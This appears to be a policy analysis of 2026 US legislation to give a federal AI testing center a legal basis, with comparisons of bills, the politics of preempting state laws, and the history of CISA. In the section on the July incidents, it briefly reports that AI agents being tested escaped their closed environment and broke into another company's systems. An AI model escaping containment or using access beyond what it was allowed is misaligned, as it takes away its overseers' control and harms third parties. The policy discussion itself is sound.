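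The whole section on the center would expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, for example, the dates would be:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline to establish the center |
| 31 March 2027 | Deadline to appoint a director |
| 29 June 2027 | Deadline to define a covered system |
| 31 December 2031 | The section expires |
| 30 September 2032 | Last day of the final fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money |

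The authorization is therefore written to last nine months longer than the center's legal basis, but it would end early because it is part of the section that expires. The mismatch would disappear only if the bill became law after September 2027.

After the section expired, NIST could still run the center under its general powers, as it does now. Developers might lose more, because the confidentiality rules and the ban on using their information for regulation would expire with the section, and the bill has no clause that preserves them for information already shared. Older laws would still protect trade secrets, but a developer might hesitate to share sensitive material in the section's final year.

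### The Senate bill

Young and Cantwell introduced S. 3952 on 26 February 2026. They had adapted the bill to the Trump administration's priorities, including what *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) calls the "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI".

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would write the center into the NIST Act, with no end date. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions would include assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming, improving test methods and finding ways to detect AI-generated content. Some others are far from the center's current work, such as keeping a list of occupations that need more training and examining how the government could use AI against fraud.

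Like the 2024 version, the bill assigns the most sensitive tests to a separate program that NIST and the Department of Energy would run together. The center would examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop weapons, but the section on the center does not direct it to test whether models can help develop them. The House committee's bill would combine these tasks in one office.

The bill also keeps the 2024 confidentiality rules, so a developer could still exclude evaluators from other agencies by labeling its model confidential.

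The bill would have NIST's director establish the center and consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least every three months. It does not create a separate director's post for the center or give the center a role in White House policymaking. The bill is stricter than H.R. 9363 about foreign influence. It would bar any entity owned, controlled or influenced by an adversary government from using the center's resources, wherever that entity is located.

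### Lieu's bill

Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the closest to the House bill of 2024, which Lieu cosponsored. It keeps that bill's six-year limit and mostly optional activities, and NIST still need not establish the center unless Congress provides money. The main difference is the center's name, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

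Lieu also kept "safety" in the center's purpose, alongside reliability, robustness, resilience and security. The center would have to support research on "demonstrable safety risks" from the use and misuse of AI, a phrase that could cover accidents as well as attacks. Of the four proposals, Lieu's most clearly calls for the center to study unintended harm.

NIST's director, or someone the director chose, would lead the center, much as Arvind Raman has done since July 2026. This would avoid a long vacancy, but it could leave the center with a part-time leader.

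The bill also keeps the 2024 requirement for confidential and anonymous ways to report violations of scientific integrity rules. An employee could use them to report a suspicion that an official had changed a finding for political reasons. This protection might be useful if political pressure on the center increased, though the bill would not require anyone to publish the disputed finding. None of the other three texts has a similar clause for the center.

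### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is much more ambitious than the Senate bill. Dated 2 June, it gives the center 27 duties. It repeats most of the Senate bill's 17 functions almost word for word and adds evaluations of American and foreign systems, advice to the president on AI safety, and the licensing of outside auditors for frontier developers.

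The draft tells the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center but does not place it in NIST. One of the center's duties is to "collaborate" with NIST's laboratories, which suggests it might be outside NIST. The Secretary could leave it in NIST or make it a separate part of the department.

The center could also charge fees to the auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees could not exceed the center's costs. The money would go into a separate fund that the director could spend without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. This would protect the center from budget cuts and delays but make it partly dependent on the companies it oversees.

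The draft sets no limit on the number of specially paid experts and would remove the existing limit of 15 for NIST as a whole. The director would have the same place in White House discussions as under H.R. 9363. The center would have to publish regular summaries of the auditors' findings, with sensitive details removed. But the section on the center includes no general requirement that the center publish its own evaluations.

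For its rules on developers, the draft defines a frontier model in its text as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is clear to companies but would exclude a smaller model with equally dangerous abilities. The center's own evaluations would not be limited to frontier models.

The section on the center would expire after three years, the shortest period of the four. It also needs more editing. It defines "foreign adversary" but refers to "foreign competitors", an undefined term that could include French or British companies. A requirement to consult other agencies about evaluations mistakenly cites a paragraph on international standards.

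Obernolte has since divided some of this material between separate bills. The June bill, H.R. 9363, covers the center. On 23 July he introduced a bill, drawn from the draft, on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill is called the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, and Trahan is a cosponsor (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

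### The four texts compared

| | AI Security and Innovation Act, as approved in committee | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Duties | Must evaluate AI systems and offer voluntary testing agreements | Develop best practices, assess AI systems and improve test methods | May evaluate AI; must support research on its risks | Must evaluate AI systems, develop guidance and license auditors |
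| Independence | Director chosen by the Secretary, with a role in White House AI policy | Under NIST's director; no separate head | Led by NIST's director or a designee; confidential reporting of integrity violations | Director chosen by the Secretary, with a role in White House AI policy; income from fees |
| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | May release aggregated information; no duty to publish evaluations | No rule on publishing evaluations | Must publish summaries of audits; no general duty to publish its own evaluations |
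| Hiring | Up to 15 specially paid experts | Expands an existing authority to hire technical experts | Extends NIST's special hiring authority by two years | No limit on specially paid experts |
| End date | Five years after becoming law | None for the center | Six years after becoming law | Three years after becoming law |

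## Why had none of the 2026 bills become law?

The House Science Committee approved a bill on the center without a dissenting vote in June 2026, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The bill has no obvious opponent. Party leaders probably focused instead on larger AI bills, which stalled over how strict federal rules should be and whether they should override state laws. Congress also had no deadline to meet, because the center keeps running without a statute.

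### Where each measure stood

| Measure | Furthest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June; apparently no floor vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Introduced on 26 February; apparently no committee vote |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Introduced; apparently no committee vote |
| Great American AI Act | Released in June as a discussion draft; Obernolte later introduced parts of it as separate bills |

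House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign that H.R. 9363 got a vote after that.

The yearly defense bill was again the most promising alternative. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. It is unclear whether anyone tried to add the center to the bill. The best-known fight over the final text was about AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of both parties wanted the bill to tighten export controls after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

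The other option was a spending bill in December. But Congress seemed likely to pass another stopgap instead, and leaders usually keep those short.

### No deadline

Some unrelated measures do get into stopgaps. The stopgap Congress passed in September also extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Great American AI Act draft would have renewed the same law through fiscal 2035. Banks, utilities and other industries then asked Congress to put a long renewal in the defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

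Companies immediately lose legal protection for sharing information if that law lapses, but the center will have the same staff and powers the next day if H.R. 9363 expires with this Congress on 3 January. Supporters can argue that the center is vulnerable, though they cannot name a date on which it would lose staff or powers.

### The preemption bargain

Three Republicans and three Democrats released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It offered developers one set of federal rules in place of differing state laws on how they build AI models. It offered people worried about AI's dangers federal requirements for the largest developers. The draft would also give the center a legal basis and $100 million a year.

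For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. According to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarks. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

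The center's section would also have expired after three years, so a later Congress would have had to renegotiate the center and the limits on states at about the same time.

The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little in return for preemption: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

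Preemption divides Republicans too. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called it the party's biggest internal split on technology, because many Republican members do not want to override their own states' rules. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Supporters of preemption then threatened to add a limit on such laws to that year's defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*.

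This explains why the draft stalled. But H.R. 9363 does not contain the bargain, and Democrats on the committee voted for it three weeks after the fight over the draft began.

H.R. 9363 could still be connected to preemption. After the committee vote, Roll Call described Obernolte as still leading the draft that combined the center with preemption, so the same provision was in two proposals. Anyone seeking votes for the larger proposal had a reason not to let its easiest part pass first. But there is no direct evidence that House leaders held H.R. 9363 back for this reason, and Obernolte introduced it separately, which suggests that he, at least, wanted it to advance.

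### Unfinished business in the House

The bill was not ready for the floor in June, according to its sponsor, Obernolte. He put off the question of funding, saying the right amount would be clearer "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action".

The disagreement over funding may explain a delay of some weeks. It is a less convincing explanation for five months, because it was small and did not follow party lines. Obernolte, Babin and the administration all favored more than the bill's $20 million a year, so the House could have passed the bill at that figure and raised the amount in negotiations with the Senate.

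The election calendar does not explain much in the House either. A bill with unanimous committee support is well suited to the House's faster procedure, which limits debate to 40 minutes. The House also found time for a related subject, electricity bills, which are a much better election issue than the legal status of an office in NIST. According to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026), Congress had no vote on AI regulation in sight on 15 September, but the House was preparing to vote on who pays for the power that data centers use. It passed that bill the next day.

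### The White House

The Trump administration does not appear to have taken a public position on H.R. 9363, and its record is mixed. It asked Congress for more money for the center, and the bill's voluntary tests fit the administration's preference for voluntary standards.

The administration has been able to reshape the center freely without a statute. H.R. 9363 would leave most of that freedom in place, so the White House has little reason either to fight the bill or to spend political effort passing it.

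The administration seems to have cared more about preemption. After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes that attempt as controversial within Trump's own party. If the White House wants Congress to override those laws, it would probably prefer a package that covers both the center and preemption.

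### Cruz and the Senate talks

Cruz now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, so S. 3952 needs his cooperation even to get a markup. In 2024 he attacked the institute itself, but his reported comments in the fall of 2026 were about a much larger question, the terms of a national AI safety standard. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to the "patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

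He was negotiating such a standard with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Thune, the majority leader. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) called the bill the most likely route for AI legislation that year but described disputes over how far it should go.

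By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as saying that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". There is no sign that he had held one by early December.

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of S. 3952, had been trying to write the office into law for longer than any other senator. But she was not part of Thune's negotiations, so she had no direct say in the Senate's main AI bill. Cruz had no obvious reason to give committee time to her narrower bill while he was trying to finish his own.

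### After the July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, reports that within weeks Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. His resignation was a major reason for the Senate talks, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

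These events made Congress much more interested in AI safety, which should have helped a bill on safety testing. Instead, they produced more ambitious competitors:

- Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune discussed a legal duty for developers to take reasonable care. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the draft would also override state AI laws.
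- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
- Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill on audits and transparency. He hoped to add rules on containing AI agents, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.
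- Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

The center's old allies also raised their demands. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups said they would expect a federal AI law to include, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter does not mention the center. OpenAI, another supporter from 2024, was now lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements.

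Cantwell made a similar move. Her February bill relied on voluntary standards, but in the principles she published on 7 October, she called for federal standards for frontier models, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and compliance audits. These people no longer treated codification as the main goal, though none had turned against it.

### What had changed since 2024

Republican hostility to the office itself, the main obstacle in 2024, was weaker in 2026. The office had a new name, a Republican administration was requesting money for it, and Republicans were leading the effort in both chambers to write it into law.

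Cruz's committee and the reliance on year-end bills were problems both times. Both times, an election also gave one party a reason to wait. This time it was the Democrats, who won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in November. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

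The tie to preemption and the competition from supporters of stronger rules were both new since 2024. People who thought a testing office was too much government had defeated the 2024 bills, but by late 2026 many of the most vocal people in the debate wanted much more than a testing office.

### Pass the center alone, or as part of a package?

The case for a separate bill is that Congress already agrees on most of it. Members can vote for voluntary testing without deciding what happens to California's laws or who is liable when an AI agent escapes. A statute would also give the center some protection while Congress debates the larger issues, and Congress could add duties later. If Congress waits, the administration can keep reorganizing the office.

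Congress rarely passes major technology laws, so supporters of audits or safety standards may want to put them in a single package with every popular provision, including the center's authorization. They may also worry that members who voted for the center alone would tell voters they had dealt with AI and lose interest in anything harder. An office that licenses auditors also needs more money and staff than one that runs voluntary tests, so settling the center's budget before deciding its job could mean doing the work twice.

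Supporters of preemption can also use the center to argue that the federal government is replacing state oversight, not merely removing it.

The experience of 2026 favors a separate bill. Including the center in a broader bill did not win over ARI, which had campaigned for the center for two years, or prevent the backlash among House Democrats. A provision that almost everyone supports provides little leverage, because few members want it enough to accept something they dislike in exchange. The separate bill did not reach the floor either, which counts against this view, but the cause was neglect, which is easier to fix than a disagreement over state law.

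The new majority will have to make the same choice. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu and Foster have promoted. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to protect their own authority. That dispute could delay the drafting of a package. Preemption may also become harder to negotiate, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and more states are likely to pass their own AI laws.

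Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump will still have to sign whatever passes. To pass binding rules for developers, Democrats would need votes from Republicans who probably already support a voluntary testing center.

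## Should the center only test models, or also regulate their makers?

Most proposals would keep the center as a testing body with no power over AI developers. Members of Congress who want binding rules would mostly give that power to others, such as a new Commerce Department official or the Department of Energy. Only the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would make the center a regulator, and the center would supervise private auditors more than developers.

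The powers under discussion, from weakest to strongest, are voluntary testing, setting standards, licensing private auditors, compulsory testing, and blocking a model's release. The table lists the strongest power in each proposal.

| Proposal | Strongest power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, Future of AI Innovation Act, American Leadership in AI Act | Voluntary testing and standards | The center and NIST |
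| Great American AI Act draft | Licensing private auditors | The center |
| Senator Cantwell's principles | Mandatory standards and testing | Federal agencies, including the national laboratories |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing | Department of Energy |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Blocking a model | A court, at the government's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocking a model | Secretary of Commerce |

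### How the House Science bill rules out regulation

Two clauses in H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, keep the center from regulating. Under the first, in the House Science Committee's text, the section on the center gives its director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The clause is narrower than its heading, which calls it a prohibition on regulations. Another law could still give the director such powers, and the Commerce Department would keep the ones it already has, such as export controls.

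The second clause would bar any federal, state, local or tribal government from using information that a company shares with the director "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The three amendments that the House Science Committee adopted at the markup changed neither clause.

The committee's jurisdiction may be part of the reason. It oversees NIST and federal research, while bills to regulate AI companies usually go to other committees. The FRONTIER Act, for example, went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

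### If a test found a dangerous flaw

Suppose a developer gives the center an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The testers find that a simple trick defeats its safeguards, and the model then gives a novice usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The developer plans to publish the model's weights in two weeks.

The center would tell the developer, which would probably fix the flaw or postpone the release. If the developer did neither, the center could warn the rest of the government but could not delay the release. The bill directs the center to support the exchange of information between companies and agencies, and its director could write directly to the National Security Council.

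The bill does not say whether a test result counts as information that the company shared, so it is unclear whether another agency could step in. If a result does count, the second clause would forbid the Commerce Department from using it to justify export restrictions on the model. Otherwise, the department could use it for that purpose.

Aviation law deals with a similar problem more clearly. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. A federal rule bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using those reports, or anything derived from them, to penalize anyone, except for information about accidents or crimes. H.R. 9363 does not mention derived information and makes no exception for emergencies.

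Even under a broad reading, officials could press the company in private or refuse to buy the model. Once the weights were public, the center could also download them and repeat the test without relying on anything the company had shared, but by then nobody could recall the copies.

The clause could also protect developers more than its sponsors intended. Read literally, it covers anything a company has shared with the director, even if a regulator learned the same facts elsewhere. A developer could send the center its worst findings and then argue that no state may act on them. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence to the bill that exempts information a regulator obtains independently.

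### Private auditors licensed by the center

The Great American AI Act draft would have the center license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one and undergo an audit every six months.

An applicant for a license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The center's director would approve the plan, write the rules for audits and revoke licenses when auditors failed. Developers would have to give auditors access to their records, staff and systems. The auditors would check whether a developer was following its published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

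The center would receive the reports and could order extra audits, but it could not fine a developer. It would refer violations to the Attorney General, who could seek up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

The draft also contains the ban on using companies' information to regulate them, which fits badly with this system. The House text applies the ban to information that companies give the center as part of its listed duties, which include reviewing audit results and referring problems for enforcement. A developer could therefore argue that the government may not act on a report that the law required the developer to submit. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but they would need to exempt the audits explicitly to prevent it.

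Timing is another weakness. Developers would need a licensed auditor within a year of the draft becoming law, even if the center had not licensed any by then. The audit requirement would expire two years later.

Besides the dispute over state laws, the draft met resistance from Republicans who thought regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### What would the FRONTIER Act change?

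The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would give the job of licensing auditors and writing the rules to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to the center, which the bill never mentions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, each of which must also meet the requirements for the groups before it:

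- **Frontier developers**, which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, would publish a report with each new model and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
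- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework is adequate.

Fewer companies would need a licensed auditor than under the June draft. The requirement would start only after a licensed organization had been available for a year, which would fix the timing problem.

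The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### Can an auditor decide what risk is acceptable?

Under both versions, auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and in which, for example, a model helps make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

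If auditors multiplied probability by damage, this test could be lenient. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million. It would pass easily if it earned several billion dollars, although many people would not want a private company to take that risk with their lives. The bill does not require this calculation, and auditors could give more weight to the worst outcomes, but two auditors could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

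The tools for measuring these probabilities barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI proposal because it mostly didn't define the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the same work to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the rules. The center could help with the methods, but the bill gives it no role.

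Auditors would also depend for their income on the developers that hire them. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, and auditors could lose their licenses if they approved inadequate safeguards. But the bill also makes them immune from lawsuits unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does not want to start with private auditors. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it argues that the government should hand over this work only gradually, as a healthy market develops, and must always keep the power to act when private auditors fail. The FRONTIER Act includes that power, but ARI gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

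### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached".

The process would work as follows:

1. A licensed auditor that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.
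2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it.
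5. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order before then.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. If the bill had been law in 2026, the Commerce Department might have had to use the process when it restricted exports of two Anthropic models. The requirement would have applied only if the department gave such a risk as its main reason, so it could have avoided the process by giving a different one.

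The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. That would give a great deal of power to a political appointee, whose administration might have other disputes with the developer. To limit abuse, the bill would require written reasons, publication of final orders and notice to Congress within three days.

Anthropic has proposed a weaker power. In mid-2026 it published a framework for a testing regime modeled on the FAA, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The FAA certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them and can ground an aircraft model on its own authority. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government, unlike the FAA, would have to prove an imminent catastrophic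 risk to a court before it could block an AI model. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed.

The two bills differ mainly in whether a model can be used during a court challenge. The FRONTIER Act would keep the model suspended unless the court ordered otherwise, while Anthropic's draft would allow its use until the government won. Anthropic's approach protects developers better against a mistaken or political order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, since it is a developer the law would bind.

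### Compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models would have to take part in a testing program and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

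The ban depends on whether a developer takes part in the program, not on whether its model passes the tests. A developer could legally release a model that did badly on every test. The department would give the developer a report on the risks but could not order changes.

The sponsors present the tests as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The bill does not bar regulators from using what they learn, so developers would be giving the government their most valuable secrets to help it decide how to regulate them.

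Cantwell's October principles also call for mandatory safety standards (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The principles are meant to guide executive action as well as legislation.

Senator Cantwell seems to want several agencies involved. At a hearing described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she said the federal government, including the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security, must take the lead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did not reject federal rules outright. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, wrote that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrides state laws.

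### What has voluntary access shown?

Supporters of a purely voluntary center argue that developers will show more to a body that cannot punish them. Some evidence supports this. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart can force companies to cooperate, yet developers have given CAISI models with some safeguards switched off and have credited British testers with finding flaws.

But these successes involve only companies that agreed to be tested. Nobody has to disclose refusals, so outsiders can't tell what share of important models the testers missed. Some industry officials also wanted the government to have less time with new models than Trump's June order allows.

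Developers' cooperation may also depend on the threat of regulation. While Congress debates compulsory testing, developers have a reason to show that voluntary testing works. They would have less reason to do so if Congress ruled out regulation, though there is no direct evidence of how much the threat affects their cooperation.

Tests before release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July escaped while OpenAI, their developer, was still testing them. A voluntary agreement could cover models used only internally, but only if the developer consented. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

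The center lacks legal power, and it is also short of money and staff. The British institute cannot compel testing either, but it has far more money. Compulsory access would bring the center more models without giving it the staff to test them.

### Should one body do both jobs?

Combining testing and regulation would let the people who understand the tests make the regulatory decisions. It would also make it harder to ignore the center's findings, which apparently were ignored when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. But developers would have a reason to share as little as possible with testers and to dispute every bad result. The center's scientists could spend much of their time defending their methods in court.

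Separating testing from regulation seems better, provided that the regulator can use the tester's findings in an emergency. H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act together come close to this arrangement. But if both became law unchanged, the ban on using companies' information might prevent the Secretary from suspending a model based on what the center found in a voluntary test. Even if the center had found a catastrophic risk, the Secretary might have to wait for a private auditor to find it too.

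Congress could solve this by exempting imminent catastrophic risks from the ban. Some developers might then refuse voluntary tests, but the largest would gain little, because a licensed auditor would still have access to their models. However, a company that earned less than $5 billion over three years could refuse the center's tests and would never need a licensed auditor, even if its model were dangerous.

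## What happened to other offices that began without a statute?

Congress sometimes waits a decade or more before writing an existing office into law, as it did with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 and with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in 2022. It never passed a statute establishing the US Digital Service, which Trump turned into the US DOGE Service on his first day back in office. A statute offers only limited protection, however, as CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025.

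### How a directorate became CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps power companies, election offices and others protect theirs. It began as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which the Department of Homeland Security formed in 2007.

The directorate had more basis in law than the AI center has. Congress had already provided for an under secretary to oversee cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and for several of the directorate's offices, though the department had set up the directorate on its own.

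On 24 July 2017, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill to turn it into an agency. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3359* (2017) lists eight other Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat. The committee approved the bill by voice vote two days later. The full House passed it unanimously on 11 December, according to Intelligence Community News' *House passes Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017*.

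The department also supported the bill. One of its officials, Jeanette Manfra, told two House subcommittees that the bill would "mature and streamline" the directorate (Manfra, 2018, *State of Play*). The Senate passed an amended version on 3 October 2018, the House accepted the changes on 13 November, and Trump signed it three days later.

### What the 2018 act added

The act, U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* (2018), mostly reorganized what already existed. Its main provisions were:

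- a new name for the directorate, with a clause applying every older legal reference to the new agency
- a director, a deputy director and a privacy officer, with the under secretary staying on as the first director
- a list of 11 responsibilities for the director, and three divisions to carry out the work
- a requirement that the Secretary notify Congress and the public 60 days before moving certain functions within the agency
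- several briefings and reports to Congress

The act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority, including regulatory or enforcement authority, and authorized no additional money. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to have a negligible effect on the federal budget.

The law mainly raised CISA's status. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), a report on the bill, predicted that a separate agency could recruit more easily and that the law would provide "a vehicle for robust congressional oversight". The clause on older references also spared the agency any argument about whether its existing powers still applied. The House committee's 2026 bill on the AI center has no such clause.

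### What the act did not prevent

The act gives the director no fixed term. Trump fired the first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020, after the agency contradicted Trump's claims that the presidential election was rigged.

Deeper cuts came in Trump's second term. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that the agency was looking to remove about 1,300 people in April 2025. They linked the plan to the White House's belief that CISA had helped suppress conservative views. By August 2026, the agency had lost nearly 1,000 employees through dismissals and departures, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

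The act did little to stop this because it prescribes functions and posts but doesn't say how many people the agency must employ. It requires the Secretary to provide "a staff of analysts" with suitable expertise, and a much smaller agency could still have such a staff. The 60-day notice covers moving certain functions within the agency but doesn't cover dismissing the people who perform them.

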